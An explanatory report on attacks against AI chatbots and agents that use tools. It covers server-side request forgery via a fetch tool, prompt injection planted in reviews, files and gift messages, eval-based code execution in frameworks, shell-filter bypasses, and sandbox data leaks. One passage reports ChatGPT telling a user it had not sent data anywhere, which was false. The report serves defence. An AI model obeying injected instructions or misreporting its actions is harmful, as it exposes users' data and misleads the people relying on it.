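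Tenable (2026), a security company, found the same flaw in Yuma AI's Chat AI, a chatbot that several online shops have built into their websites. Without logging in, anyone could see what a customer had bought and the delivery address by giving an order number or an email address. Tenable's advisory lists no known solution. Because many shops can install the same chatbot, one missing condition exposes customers' data at all of them.

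The leak doesn't even require an attacker, since a customer who mistypes an order number could see a stranger's address by accident.

### Internal services and the TicketOracle experiment

Companies run many services that outsiders can't reach, such as administration pages and monitoring tools. Some accept requests only from the machine they run on, through its loopback address, which a computer uses to contact itself. Their developers may decide that these services don't need a password. In server-side request forgery, an outsider gets a program on that machine to send the request, and the internal service treats it like any other request from the machine.

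A chatbot with a tool for fetching web addresses is an obvious target for this attack because the tool runs on the company's server. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built TicketOracle to test how readily different models would carry it out. TicketOracle is a concert website with an assistant that answers questions about events, prices and reviews. The assistant's one tool, fetch_event_data, accepts any address, requests it and returns the response. An administration service on the same machine lists users' phone numbers and home addresses and can delete accounts. The service requires no password, so a simple request to the right address can delete an account.

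The researchers tested seven models in April 2026. In four scenarios, the attacker typed into the chat and supplied the internal address:

- In port probing, the attacker tried to find out whether a service was running at a particular port, a numbered connection point on the machine.
- In the data leak, the attacker asked for the list of users.
- In the deletion scenario, the attacker had the assistant delete a user and report the result.
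- In the blind deletion, the service sent back an empty response, so only a log showed whether the deletion had happened.

In the fifth scenario, the attacker planted instructions in a concert review, and an innocent user asked what people thought of the concert. The table gives the number of successes in ten trials.

| Model | Port probing | Data leak | Deletion | Blind deletion | Planted review | Planted review, stricter instructions |
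|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The website and its flaws were the same in every row. Llama complied with all 40 typed requests, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 complied with none, so the choice of model matters.

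But whether a model refused a request didn't depend on how much harm the request would do. GPT-oss never revealed the list of users, yet it deleted a user every time the attacker asked. Gemini also deleted a user every time, but refused all ten blind deletions, which would have had the same effect on the database. A developer who tested either model only on blind deletions would have thought the website was safe.

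For the last column, the researchers added a list of permitted addresses to the assistant's instructions and told the model to refuse all others. This stopped every typed attack on all seven models. Results against the planted review were mixed. GPT-oss's failures fell from five to none, while Llama's rose from six to ten.

The list didn't protect Llama. It existed only as text in the context, and the host program would fetch any address that the model requested. The experiment can't show that stricter wording made Llama less safe, however, because the review changed along with the instructions. To get past the list, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian added a fake notice to the review saying that the internal address was now permitted, and this notice may account for Llama's extra failures. The numbers are also small. If the trials were independent and the underlying failure rate hadn't changed,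 a split as uneven as six and ten would still occur about 9% of the time.

### What ten trials can show

Zero failures in ten trials is weak evidence that a model is safe. In the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, robust models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 carried out the harmful action in 1% to 3% of cases. A model that fails 2% of the time has about an 82% chance of passing ten independent trials in a row.

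The trials also weren't independent, because the researchers ran all ten in a single conversation, with the model's earlier replies in the context for later ones. Claude's refusals shrank from long explanations to almost single words as the researchers repeated the request. Once a model complied, its context contained a record of that compliance, much like the fake record that got past the job board's restrictions. Ten successes in a row may therefore be closer to one result than to ten independent ones.

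The attacks were also simple, and the researchers say they didn't try to optimise them. A concert review that demands the phone numbers of the site's users, for example, is very far from the user's task. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) shows that attacks closer to the task can succeed much more often. With standard attacks in the AgentDojo test environment, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 0.8% of the time on a single attempt. When the attacker aimed for an incorrect action close to the user's task, the rate was 13.7% on a single attempt and 32.4% within three. For Claude Opus 5, the corresponding figures were 0.7%, 3.4% and 7.5%.

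GPT-5.2 never failed in TicketOracle, but nearly half of Wang and colleagues' planted database attacks worked on it. The two studies counted success differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Even so, a developer who chose GPT-5.2 for its perfect TicketOracle score would have learned little about how it would behave with a database.

The architecture determines whether the attack is possible. TicketOracle's assistant needs only information about concerts. If its tool accepted an event name, and the host program checked that name against its own list before building the address, the model could not direct a request anywhere else. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend this design, although they tested only the written instructions.

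An assistant that browses the web can't work from a fixed list, so they recommend network rules that block requests to the loopback address and to private networks. The host program also has to check where redirects lead, because a harmless-looking public page can forward the request to an internal address. The administration service should also require its own login. In TicketOracle, a login would have protected the users' accounts even from Llama, as long as the fetching tool didn't hold the password.

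## Code interpreters and command shells

A code interpreter can do far more than a database engine, because a program can read files, contact other machines and start other programs. If the shop runs its run_code tool on the machine that holds the database password, a customer who controls the code can read the password and then look up every order without using the chatbot.

Remote code execution means that an outsider can run code of their choice on someone else's machine. Flaws that allow it often score 9.8 out of 10 on the usual severity scale.

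### Tools that run code on purpose and by accident

The shop's run_code tool is built to run code, so a customer who gets the model to write an unusual program is using it as designed. The danger then depends on what the shop's isolation allows the running code to reach.

Some other tools run code although nobody meant them to. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) searched for such flaws in 39,884 public repositories of MCP servers, programs that offer tools to chatbots through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. It excluded tools meant to run commands. The software first traced paths in the code from a tool's arguments to a sink, an operation that is unsafe to run on untrusted input. It then repeatedly rewrote a plain-language request until a model called the tool with an argument that reached the sink. It confirmed 106 new flaws, of which 67 have so far received CVE identifiers,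 entry numbers in the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

One flaw was in bytebot, an agent that operates a desktop computer. Its tool for saving a file inserted the file's path into a shell command that ran with administrator rights, so anyone who could influence the path could run commands as the administrator of the agent's container. A developer couldn't have known this from the tool's description, which only covered writing files.

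Some of the 106 flaws let tools fetch internal addresses or open files outside their permitted folder, rather than run code. There was about one flaw for every 376 repositories. That rate doesn't measure how many servers let a model run code, because Sun and colleagues left out tools that do so by design.

### When a calculator is a code interpreter

The simplest way to write a calculator tool in Python takes two lines:

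```python
def calculate(expression):
    return eval(expression)
```

Given 12.50 + 4.80 / 4, the calculate tool returns 13.7. But Python's eval function evaluates any Python expression, including one that calls functions to read files or start other programs, so the tool is a code interpreter. A developer checking the shop's tools for dangerous ones would notice run_code but might well overlook calculate because its name sounds harmless.

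A safe calculator takes a little more work:

```python
import ast, operator

OPERATIONS = {
    ast.Add: operator.add, ast.Sub: operator.sub,
    ast.Mult: operator.mul, ast.Div: operator.truediv,
}

def compute(node):
    if isinstance(node, ast.Constant) and type(node.value) in (int, float):
        return node.value
    if isinstance(node, ast.BinOp) and type(node.op) in OPERATIONS:
        return OPERATIONS[type(node.op)](compute(node.left), compute(node.right))
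    raise ValueError("not simple arithmetic")

def calculate(expression):
    return compute(ast.parse(expression, mode="eval").body)
```

Here Python parses the expression into a tree without running it. For the refund, the top of the tree is an addition, with 12.50 on one side and a division on the other. The compute function works through the tree and accepts only numbers and four operations, so a function call in the expression raises an error. This version doesn't accept negative numbers, which would need another line of code. It also leaves out powers, because a short expression with repeated powers can keep a server busy for hours.

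Developers have repeatedly made the eval mistake or a similar one. In April 2023, LangChain's component for mathematical questions passed the model's output to Python's exec function, according to GitLab's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023). A later version used a library for numerical expressions instead, but the component was still open to attack because that library's evaluation function called eval, according to Wiz's *CVE-2023-39631*. GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023) lists LangChain 0.0.308 as the fixed version.

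Griptape, another framework, had a calculator that used exec. Snyk's *Remote Code Execution (RCE) Affecting griptape package, versions [,0.18.0)* (2023) credits Tong Liu, the lead author of the LLMSmith study described below, with discovering the flaw. In March 2025 the same kind of flaw turned up in a calculator from Composio, according to GitLab's *CVE-2024-8953* (2025). In May 2026, GCVE (2026) listed another such flaw in MCP Calculate Server, which is built for arithmetic.

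PraisonAI, a framework for teams of agents, published an example server in which a calculate tool used eval and anyone on the network could send a message without logging in. Rapid7 describes a test in which one such message led Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to pass code to the tool, and the code created a marker file on the server. PraisonAI now tells developers to parse expressions and allow only arithmetic. It also warns them against the common half-measure of using eval with Python's built-in functions removed.

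### How LLMSmith traced user input to code execution

In 2024, Liu and colleagues used their software, LLMSmith, to find many chains of function calls, including the one in LangChain that leads from a question about a table to Python's exec. LLMSmith starts from a function that runs code, such as exec or eval, and works backwards. It searches the framework's files for mentions of that function, identifies the function that calls it, then looks for that function's callers, and so on until it reaches a function that application developers use directly.

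Searching backwards saves much work because most files in a framework are unrelated to running code. LangChain had more than 1,600 Python files. PyCG, an existing tool that maps all the calls in a program, ran for over 24 hours on LangChain and LlamaIndex without producing a result. LLMSmith took 44 seconds for all 11 frameworks in the study and found 51 chains. The average chain was two to six functions long, depending on the framework.

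A chain shows that one function can lead to another, but an outsider may have no control over the data that reaches the end of it. LLMSmith doesn't track that data, so the researchers checked the chains by hand and found that 44 of the 51 could run arbitrary code. Since several chains could belong to one flaw, they counted 20 flaws, of which 19 allowed remote code execution and one allowed reading and writing files. The flaws received 13 CVE identifiers. Auto-GPT was the only framework with none, because it ran generated code in a container, though other researchers had already found a way out of that container.

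A prompt could trigger 17 of the 20 flaws. The other three didn't depend on a model's output. Two involved loading a file that an attacker had prepared, and one a direct request to the framework's programming interface.

The count depends on what counts as a flaw. The list includes Griptape's calculator, but also Lagent's PythonInterpreter and MetaGPT's DataInterpreter, which are meant to run code. Those two probably wouldn't qualify under the rule that Sun and colleagues used. A company that offers either kind of component to the public without isolation has the same problem, but a developer can fix a calculator by rewriting it so that it only calculates, while an interpreter must still run code.

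### Attacks on 51 live applications

Flaws in a framework matter only if someone uses it to build an application that outsiders can access. Liu and colleagues therefore tested 51 web applications, 24 with public source code and 27 without. They chose the first group because its code called vulnerable functions, and found the second by searching app directories for similar descriptions.

The researchers tested the applications in stages. They first asked a simple question to see whether the application worked, then asked for results that a model could hardly produce without running code, such as the hash (a kind of fingerprint) of a random string. They needed this second stage because some applications made up convincing output for code they had never run. Only 20 of the 51 applications passed it. The researchers then tried a harmless system command, a connection to their own server, and finally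 a program that would give them lasting remote control.

The researchers broke into 17 applications, of which one allowed SQL injection and 16 allowed code execution. Fourteen of the 16 gave them control of the server, and four of those 14 also gave them administrator rights. Two of the four were already running as administrator, and the other two had badly set file permissions.

Seven of the 16 needed no trickery. In another seven, the researchers had to word the message so that the model ignored its instructions, and in two they had to get around restrictions on the code.

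The other 34 applications resisted for reasons that mostly had little to do with security:

| Why the attack failed | Source public | Source not public |
|---|---|---|
| The application was broken | 7 | 6 |
| It could not run code | 1 | 9 |
| It restricted what users could type | 1 | 2 |
| It ran the code in the user's browser | 0 | 2 |
| Other or unknown | 1 | 5 |

The researchers broke into 17 (61%) of the 28 applications that worked and could run code. They had searched for applications that seemed vulnerable, so this figure isn't an estimate for chatbots in general. The models also dated from 2023 and 2024, when models were much easier to manipulate.

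Overall, attacks succeeded on 58% of the applications with public source code and 11% of the others. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to being able to read the code. Another possible reason is that nine of the closed applications in the table could not run code. But even excluding these and the applications that did not work, the researchers broke into 14 of 16 open applications and three of 12 closed ones. Some of the remaining difference could come from how they chose the two groups.

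The two applications that ran code in the browser had the most thorough protection. They used Pyodide, a version of Python that runs inside a web page, so a user who typed a malicious request could attack only their own computer. Pyodide's drawbacks include a slow first load and a limited choice of libraries.

An attacker who controls the server can also harm everyone else who uses the application. Working on local copies, Liu and colleagues changed an application's code so that it gave other users false answers or secretly copied the keys they entered to pay for a model. In the shop, a customer who took control of the server could make the chatbot tell every later customer to send card details to another address.

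Later research has extended the search to more software. In *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automated the testing of agents, and their findings have received 23 CVE identifiers. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) groups this work with LLMSmith and the studies of SQL injection through prompts as further cases of model output reaching familiar sinks.

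### Repairs that left the flaw in place

Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, wanted a chatbot that could answer questions about its ratings, such as which lightweight snowblower had scored highest. One prototype used the LangChain component that Liu and colleagues had reported, in which the model writes Python to search a table. The organisation hired the security company Include Security to review it.

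The vulnerability databases recommended upgrading LangChain to version 0.0.325. According to Consumer Reports' *Who's Verifying the Verifier*, reviewers who read the code behind the upgrade found that the developers had labelled the dangerous component as deprecated and moved it to an experimental directory, where it still ran whatever the model wrote. A function named "sanitize" removed only spaces, formatting marks and the word "python" from around the code. Developers had discussed proper isolation in several threads, but an automated assistant closed the threads after they became inactive.

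Moving the component helped somewhat, because a developer now had to choose an experimental package to get it. But anyone who relied on the version number would have believed the flaw was gone. Consumer Reports reconsidered whether it needed a Python interpreter and began trying other approaches. Answering its snowblower question requires a search and a sort, which a much narrower tool can do.

Langroid's component for answering questions about tables, the subject of another of the 20 findings, shows how hard it is to keep an interpreter safe by filtering its input. In May 2025, GitLab's *CVE-2025-46724* (2025) reported that the component evaluated expressions in a way that allowed code injection. The developers added a filter, but NVD's *CVE-2026-25481 Detail* describes a mistake in one of its checks that let attackers bypass it. In July 2026, OSV's *Sandbox Escape to Remote Code Execution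 via Incomplete eval() Mitigation in TableChatAgent* (2026) reported a third flaw, with the maximum severity of 10, in agents with the "full_eval" setting switched on. This flaw again involved an attempt to make eval safe by limiting what the code could access.

### Two flaws in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel

On 7 May 2026, Microsoft published details of two flaws that its researchers had found in its agent framework, Semantic Kernel. The framework's developers had already fixed both. One flaw involved a search tool that unexpectedly contained a code interpreter. The other allowed an attacker to take over the host even though no tool ran code where it shouldn't.

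#### CVE-2026-26030: a search that ran code

To demonstrate the first flaw, the researchers built an agent that finds hotels. When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model outputs a call to the search tool with "Paris" as the city. So far, this is like the shop's look_up_order, where the model supplies a single value.

The difference was that the framework pasted the city into a line of Python, a small function that checks whether each hotel's city is Paris, and ran that line with eval to filter the list. A programmer who pastes the surname O'Brien into an SQL query makes the same mistake. If an attacker got the model to supply a "city" containing a quotation mark and some Python, the extra text became part of the program.

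The framework's developers had foreseen this danger and added three protections. The code had to be one small function, it could not contain any name on a list of dangerous names, and it ran without Python's built-in functions, such as those that open files.

The researchers got past all three. Their code fitted inside a valid function, used names that the list had left out, and didn't need the built-in functions. In Python, even a simple value is connected to the rest of the language through its type, and code can follow those connections to functions that start other programs. A single prompt opened the Windows calculator on the machine running the agent, which is a traditional, harmless way to prove that an attacker could have run anything.

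The repair replaced the main list of forbidden names with lists of permitted constructs. A filter may now contain comparisons, logic, arithmetic and fixed values, may call only approved functions, and may refer by name only to the record it is checking. The safe calculator above works the same way. If the developers leave something off a list of permitted constructs, the omission usually makes a legitimate search fail, whereas an attacker can look for gaps in a list of forbidden names.

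The flaw affected only agents that used a Python version of the framework before 1.39.4 and searched its in-memory document store with the default filter. An attacker also had to influence the model's input. The researchers demonstrated the attack on a model they ran themselves. This shows that the attack was possible, but not how often a well-defended commercial model would supply the malicious "city".

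#### CVE-2026-25592: a file in the wrong place

The second flaw was in the version of the framework for .NET, Microsoft's programming platform. This version has a tool that runs the model's Python code in an isolated environment in Microsoft's cloud, away from the machine that runs the agent. Programmers sometimes need to fetch a finished file from that environment, so the framework includes a download function that runs on the agent's machine. Someone had accidentally marked that function as a tool the model could call.

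The model could therefore choose both which file to fetch and where on the host to save it, and the framework didn't check the destination. The attack took three steps:

1. Injected text led the model to call the code tool, which created a malicious script inside the isolated environment, where it could do no harm to the host.
2. The model then called the download function and gave a destination on the host, the folder of programs that Windows starts when a user signs in.
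3. At the next sign-in, Windows ran the script.

Each call was valid, and each function did what it was programmed to do. The isolation also worked in the sense that the script never broke out on its own, but the host program transferred it out of the isolated environment at the model's request.

The developers ended this attack by removing the mark that made the function a tool, so the model could no longer call it. They also added a check on destinations for programmers who call the function themselves. Versions 1.71.0 and later include the fix. A related upload function accepted any file on the host, so an attacker could have used an injection to copy passwords or keys into the isolated environment.

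Developers need different checks to find the two flaws. Finding the first requires tracing the city argument from the tool call to eval, several functions deep in the framework. A developer could have found the second by comparing the list of tools offered to the model with the tools the agent needed. Microsoft advises developers to treat any argument the model can influence as if an attacker had written it, and this advice covers both flaws.

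### Why filters on command text fail

Many coding agents have a tool that passes a line of text to a shell, a program that reads commands and starts other programs. The agents need this tool to install libraries, build software and run tests. The commands usually run with all the rights of the developer's account, including access to passwords and cloud credentials. To make this safer, some host programs compare each command with a list of dangerous patterns and block or hold any that match.

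The trouble is that a shell rewrites a line before running it. Take this harmless command, which lists the files in the user's home folder:

```bash
ls $HOME
```

Bash, one of the most common shells, rewrites a command line before running it. In the line ls $HOME, for example, it replaces $HOME with the path of the user's home directory, such as /home/maria, before it starts the ls program. A filter that searches the original line for /home/maria finds nothing, although ls receives that text. Bash also removes quotation marks and can replace part of a line with the output of another command. Someone who knows these rules can write a line in which a forbidden word appears only after the filter has approved the line and Bash has rewritten it.

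Adding patterns doesn't solve this, because the text the filter checks still differs from the text that takes effect. Pattern lists can also miss a command that decodes disguised text and passes the result to a second shell. Many everyday programs can delete or overwrite files when given certain options, so a list of dangerous program names will miss those uses.

In *GuardFall*, a survey by the security company Adversa AI, Ben Simon (2026) tested 11 popular open-source agents against these old tricks. Harmful commands could reach the shell in ten of them, but only five of those ten had a filter that the tricks defeated.

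| What stands between the model and the shell | Agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns matched against the raw text | Hermes, opencode, Goose | Nearly everything got through, including 16 of 16 test commands on opencode and 22 of 23 on Goose |
| Patterns matched after splitting the command into words | Cline (optional setting), Roo-Code | 2 of 13 got through on Cline and 4 of 18 on Roo-Code |
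| A person approves commands, with no filter | Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | No protection once the user turns approval off |
| A container | OpenHands, SWE-agent | Protected until the user switches to running commands directly on the host |
| Analysis of the command's structure | Continue | 0 of 21 ran without permission |

Splitting the command into words, roughly as Bash does, removed most of the weakness in Cline and Roo-Code. The remaining failures involved commands nested inside quoted text and ordinary programs with destructive options.

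An attack also needs a model that will write the command and a setup that runs it without anyone's approval. In Ben Simon's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reliably refused a direct request to run a destructive command, but it often wrote the same command when the request looked like part of a project's routine instructions. Current models may behave differently. Commands often run without approval on servers that test new code automatically, because nobody is there to ask. A hostile project can also cause a command to run without approval. For example, Aider reads a settings file from the project it is working on, and that file can switch on automatic tests and specify the command to run.

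A filter that checks only commands cannot detect destructive code in the files those commands run. In one of the tests, an outside contributor proposes a change to a company's software, and an agent reviews it. The contributor has edited the project's build file to delete the company's cloud credentials before the project's tests begin. The agent then runs those tests with the usual short command. Ben Simon carried out this attack on Plandex, which has no filter, but a filter that checked only the command would not have blocked it, because the destructive line was in the build file.

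Continue did best because it leaves some decisions to the user. It splits the command into words, examines any nested commands separately, and asks the user whenever the line contains a variable or passes text to another interpreter. It blocks a short list of plainly destructive commands outright. In a live test, in its normal mode inside a code editor, it blocked or asked about all 24 harmful commands. It also asks about many harmless ones, because ordinary commands often contain variables such as $HOME.

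Those interruptions tempt people to turn off the questions. When Ben Simon ran Continue from the command line in its automatic mode, 18 of the 24 commands ran or would have run, and only the six on the blocked list were stopped. Most of Continue's protection therefore came from having a person there to answer the questions.

The developer of a tool with one narrow job can often avoid the shell. Programming languages can start another program directly and pass it each argument as a separate value, much as a parameterised query passes a surname to a database. No shell then rewrites the text, but the developer still has to check that the program won't treat a value as an option that changes what it does. Bytebot's tool could have saved its file with Python's or JavaScript's ordinary file functions, without starting another program. A general coding agent can't avoid the shell so easily, because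 every project has its own build and test commands, which the agent's developers can't know in advance.

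## What a sandbox contains and what it lets through

If the model's code has to run, the developer can limit what it can reach by running it in a sandbox. For the shop's run_code tool, the developer can judge the risk by comparing what the code can reach with what a refund calculation needs. Developers usually describe a sandbox by its technology, such as a container or a virtual machine, but knowing the technology helps little in judging the risk.

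| What the code might reach | What a refund calculation needs | Risk if the sandbox allows more |
|---|---|---|
| Files | None | The code reads or changes customer records |
| Secrets, such as passwords | None | The code copies the database password |
| The network | None | The code sends data out or attacks other machines |
| Computing resources | A fraction of a second and very little memory | The code slows down or stops the shop's website |
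| Whatever remains or comes back afterwards | One number | The code affects a later customer or another program |

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) distinguishes two boundaries. The boundary between the sandbox and the host machine stops code from deleting the host's files or installing malware there. The boundary between the sandbox and the rest of the network protects the data inside the sandbox, as well as other people's machines, from the code. A product can protect the host well but still leave the data in the sandbox exposed.

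### Four kinds of isolation

Every operating system has a kernel, the core program that opens files, allocates memory and sends network traffic for other programs. The main kinds of isolation differ in how much the running code shares with the host, including whether it shares the kernel.

Restrictions within the programming language share the most with the host program, because the code runs inside it and the program itself tries to block dangerous operations. Langroid and Semantic Kernel both relied on such filters, and researchers got past them. A WebAssembly runtime is a sturdier version, because code inside it can use only the functions the runtime provides.

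Code in a container has its own view of the files, processes and network, but it still uses the host's kernel. One flaw in that kernel can be enough to let the code escape, according to *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026). Lighter tools, such as bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS, restrict an ordinary program and also depend on the host's kernel. Google's gVisor puts a substitute kernel between the code and the host's kernel, which makes escape harder but slows programs that make many requests to the kernel.

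A virtual machine has its own kernel, so hostile code would also have to break through the software that runs the virtual machine. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine that starts quickly. Amazon uses microVMs to run its cloud customers' code.

The last option is to run the code in the user's browser, as two applications in the LLMSmith study did. This keeps the code off the company's servers, but the browser may hold the user's logged-in session, so the developer has to isolate the code from the rest of the page.

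Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, give rough start-up times for several of these tools.

| Isolation | Uses the host's kernel? | Start-up time | Main inconvenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| bubblewrap | Yes | 30 ms | Someone has to list the permitted files |
| Docker container | Yes | 300 ms | Someone has to build and update an image of the software |
| gVisor | Mostly not | 200 ms | Some build tools run slowly or fail |
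| Firecracker microVM | No | 100 ms | It needs hardware support for virtual machines |

Wang and Zheng developed a competing tool that starts in about 6 ms, and they ran detailed benchmarks only on that tool and Docker. In those tests, the Redis database handled about 76% as many requests in Docker as it did without isolation.

A shop customer who already waits for five model runs would hardly notice another 0.3 seconds. But a coding agent might run 60 short commands for one task, and starting a new Docker container for each would add 18 seconds, compared with about two seconds for bubblewrap. The microVM in the table starts faster than the Docker container, so stronger isolation isn't always slower.

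Inconvenience may matter more than speed. Prasakis informally surveyed 68 people who use coding agents, most of them from Prasakis's own professional and university circles, and found that fewer than 40% ran the agents in a sandbox. But a sandbox can save people work. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut approval requests by 84% in the company's internal use of Claude Code, its coding agent. Fewer requests should make people less likely to approve everything without reading it.

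### What chatbots and coding agents use

| Product | Where the code runs | Network access |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's data analysis | A container on OpenAI's servers | Direct connections blocked |
| ChatGPT's Canvas | The user's browser | Through the browser |
| OpenAI's hosted sandboxes for agents | A Linux workspace on OpenAI's servers | On unless the developer restricts it |
| Claude's code execution tool | A container on Anthropic's servers | None |
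| Claude Code on a user's computer | Under bubblewrap or Seatbelt, if the user turns them on | Approved sites only |
| Claude Code in the cloud | A virtual machine run by Anthropic | A default list of permitted sites |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Under bubblewrap, Seatbelt or Windows restrictions | Restricted |

The terms a company uses don't always show which kind of isolation its product has. OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Code Interpreter*, calls each "container" a "fully sandboxed virtual machine". But Park examined ChatGPT's data analysis feature in *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II* and found a Docker container. The programmers' version may work differently, or OpenAI may run the containers inside virtual machines.

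Many coding agents have no built-in sandbox. *Harness Engineering* (2026) compared the source code of 11 agent systems in July and found that five, including Aider and OpenCode, lacked one.

A sandbox may also cover only part of an agent. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but its file tools and any tool servers from other companies still run directly on the user's computer. Anthropic therefore advises people who let the agent act without approval to run the whole program inside a container, a virtual machine or a broader version of the sandbox.

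### A customer file and an open network

Suppose the shop's manager asks for a chart of last month's refunds. The host program copies a file with customers' names and addresses into a microVM that has open internet access. The model writes a short program that prints the first few rows to show how the file is laid out. One row contains a gift message with injected instructions, and the model follows them. Its next program draws the chart and also sends the whole file to a stranger's server.

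The microVM kept the code off the shop's own machine, as intended, but the shop had put the customers' data inside the microVM and left a way for it to get out. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, writes that isolation without control of outgoing traffic "contains the process, not its consequences". Tuttle's employer, Vercel, sells sandboxes with such controls, but the argument applies to any supplier's sandbox.

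The shop can turn off the network, because drawing a chart doesn't require it. In OpenAI's hosted sandboxes, the developer has to do this, because outgoing connections are on by default. The container described in Anthropic's *Code execution tool* has no internet access, so the model's code can't download any library that Anthropic hasn't already installed.

Other jobs need a connection, but the developer can limit it to certain sites. OpenAI accepts a list of up to 100 exact host names, and any site that a permitted page redirects to needs its own entry. Such a list controls which sites data can reach, but not who receives it there. If the shop permits a file-sharing site, for example, the stranger may have an account there too. Wang and Zheng therefore argue that useful rules often have to cover the type of request and the exact page as well as the site. Tuttle also recommends limiting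 when a program can connect, so that it can install libraries during set-up but loses its connection before any generated code runs.

Even a closed network can let data out. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes how researchers got data out of ChatGPT's code environment through a network service that its designers had left available. In their demonstration, a user uploaded medical test results, and the patient's name and the chatbot's assessment reached the researchers' server. ChatGPT showed no warning, and when the user asked, it said it had not sent the data anywhere. OpenAI finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026.

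In September, eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) reported another gap that Check Point had found. Code environments belonging to different ChatGPT accounts could exchange messages through a shared internal service, which OpenAI has since shut down. Developers therefore have to count shared internal services among the things the code can reach.

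Isolation can also fail outright, as it did in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026.

### A database password and no network

Suppose run_code has no network access, but a programmer has copied the chatbot's settings file, including the database password, into the tool's sandbox. The code has no legitimate use for the password because it can't contact the database, but it can print it. The host program adds whatever the code prints to the context, and the model can then repeat the password to the customer. Blocking network access doesn't prevent this, because the tool must still return its output to the model.

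The shop could restrict the output. Order 48213 cost £54.80 in total, so the host program might accept only a whole number of pence from 0 to 5,480. One such number can carry

$$\log_2 5481 \approx 12.4 \text{ bits}$$

of information. A random password of 16 letters and digits contains about $16 \log_2 62 \approx 95$ bits, so hostile code could still get all of it out in eight runs. The check makes the leak slower and easier to notice, but only removing the password prevents it.

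Some programs need to use a protected service. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that generated code can still read a stored secret if the developer places it in the code's environment. The guide recommends a credential broker, a program outside the sandbox that adds the secret to approved requests as they leave. Anthropic does this when Claude Code works in the cloud. The agent's code sends a request to upload its changes, and a separate program checks the request, including which branch of the project it would change, before adding the user's real access token.

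A broker prevents code from copying a password, which an attacker could otherwise use long after the sandbox has closed. It doesn't prevent the code from misusing the broker's access during the run. If the shop's broker forwards any query to a database account that can read every order, hostile code can collect all the customers' addresses without seeing the password. The broker should accept only lookups of the logged-in customer's orders, the same limit that look_up_order needs.

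### A harmless run and a trusting program

In a third case, the sandbox has no network access and no secrets. The manager uploads a supplier's price list and asks the chatbot to convert it to the format the shop's website uses. Hidden text in the list leads the model to write a program that sets the price of a frying pan to one penny. The program only reads one file and writes another, so it does no harm inside the sandbox. That night, the website's import software loads the new file, and customers start buying frying pans for a penny.

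The sandbox couldn't have prevented this, because the manager had asked for the file. The import software has permission to change prices, and it accepted a file that a stranger had influenced. It should treat the file like any other outside input, for example by holding back any price that has fallen by more than half until a person checks it. Wang and Zheng acknowledge the same limit in their tool, which restricts what each stage of a job can do but not the content it passes to the next stage.

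Park demonstrated a version of this problem in ChatGPT. An injected prompt started a background program inside the sandbox, which detected documents the user uploaded and replaced their links with phishing links. The user could then download an altered document and send it to colleagues. The program disappeared when the session ended, but sessions could last several hours.

Coding agents are especially exposed because their purpose is to change files that other programs will use. Anthropic warns that if code in Claude Code's sandbox can write to certain settings files, it can add commands that run outside the sandbox the next time the user starts the agent. The broader version of the sandbox blocks changes to some of these files. But on Linux it lists the files to protect when it starts, so it doesn't protect them in projects that the agent creates or downloads later.

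This pattern appears to be common. Pillar Security's *Our week of sandbox escapes had seven real work examples* covers more than nine flaws that software makers had confirmed. Usually, a trusted program outside the sandbox ran or loaded something the agent had influenced, and the agent almost never broke the sandbox itself. In the second Semantic Kernel flaw, the host program similarly copied a malicious script out of the sandbox.

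A sandbox that stays open can also carry files or running programs from one user to the next. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* therefore recommends a new sandbox for each session, but hosted services keep sandboxes for a while so that users can continue their work. OpenAI's Code Interpreter discards a container after 20 minutes without use, while Anthropic lets developers restore one for up to 30 days. The shop should never reuse a container for a different customer.

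### Exhausting the processor, memory and disk

Code that is given no files, secrets or network access can still use up the resources of the machine it runs on. An endless loop can occupy a processor, and a program that keeps creating data can fill the memory or the disk. If run_code shares a machine with the shop's website, one customer's program could take the website offline.

In *Running in CIRCLE?*, Chua (2025) tested whether models would write and run such programs. The CIRCLE benchmark has 1,260 prompts, divided equally among processor time, memory and disk space. Sixty directly request a demanding task. The other 1,200, which Chua calls indirect prompts, combine 60 different tasks with 20 innocent-sounding introductions, such as a claim that the user is adjusting a server's capacity.

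Chua sent the prompts to seven models from OpenAI and Google that could run code on their makers' servers. GPT-4.1, one of the seven, then classified each outcome. In the table, "other" means the model suggested a safer task, asked a question, or wrote code that failed or did less than the prompt required.

| Model | Refused | Completed the task | Ran out of time | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.6% | 16.4% | 28.3% | 53.7% |
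| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 4.0% | 20.3% | 53.0% | 22.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 4.8% | 19.8% | 65.1% | 10.4% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.0% | 40.5% | 20.9% | 37.7% |
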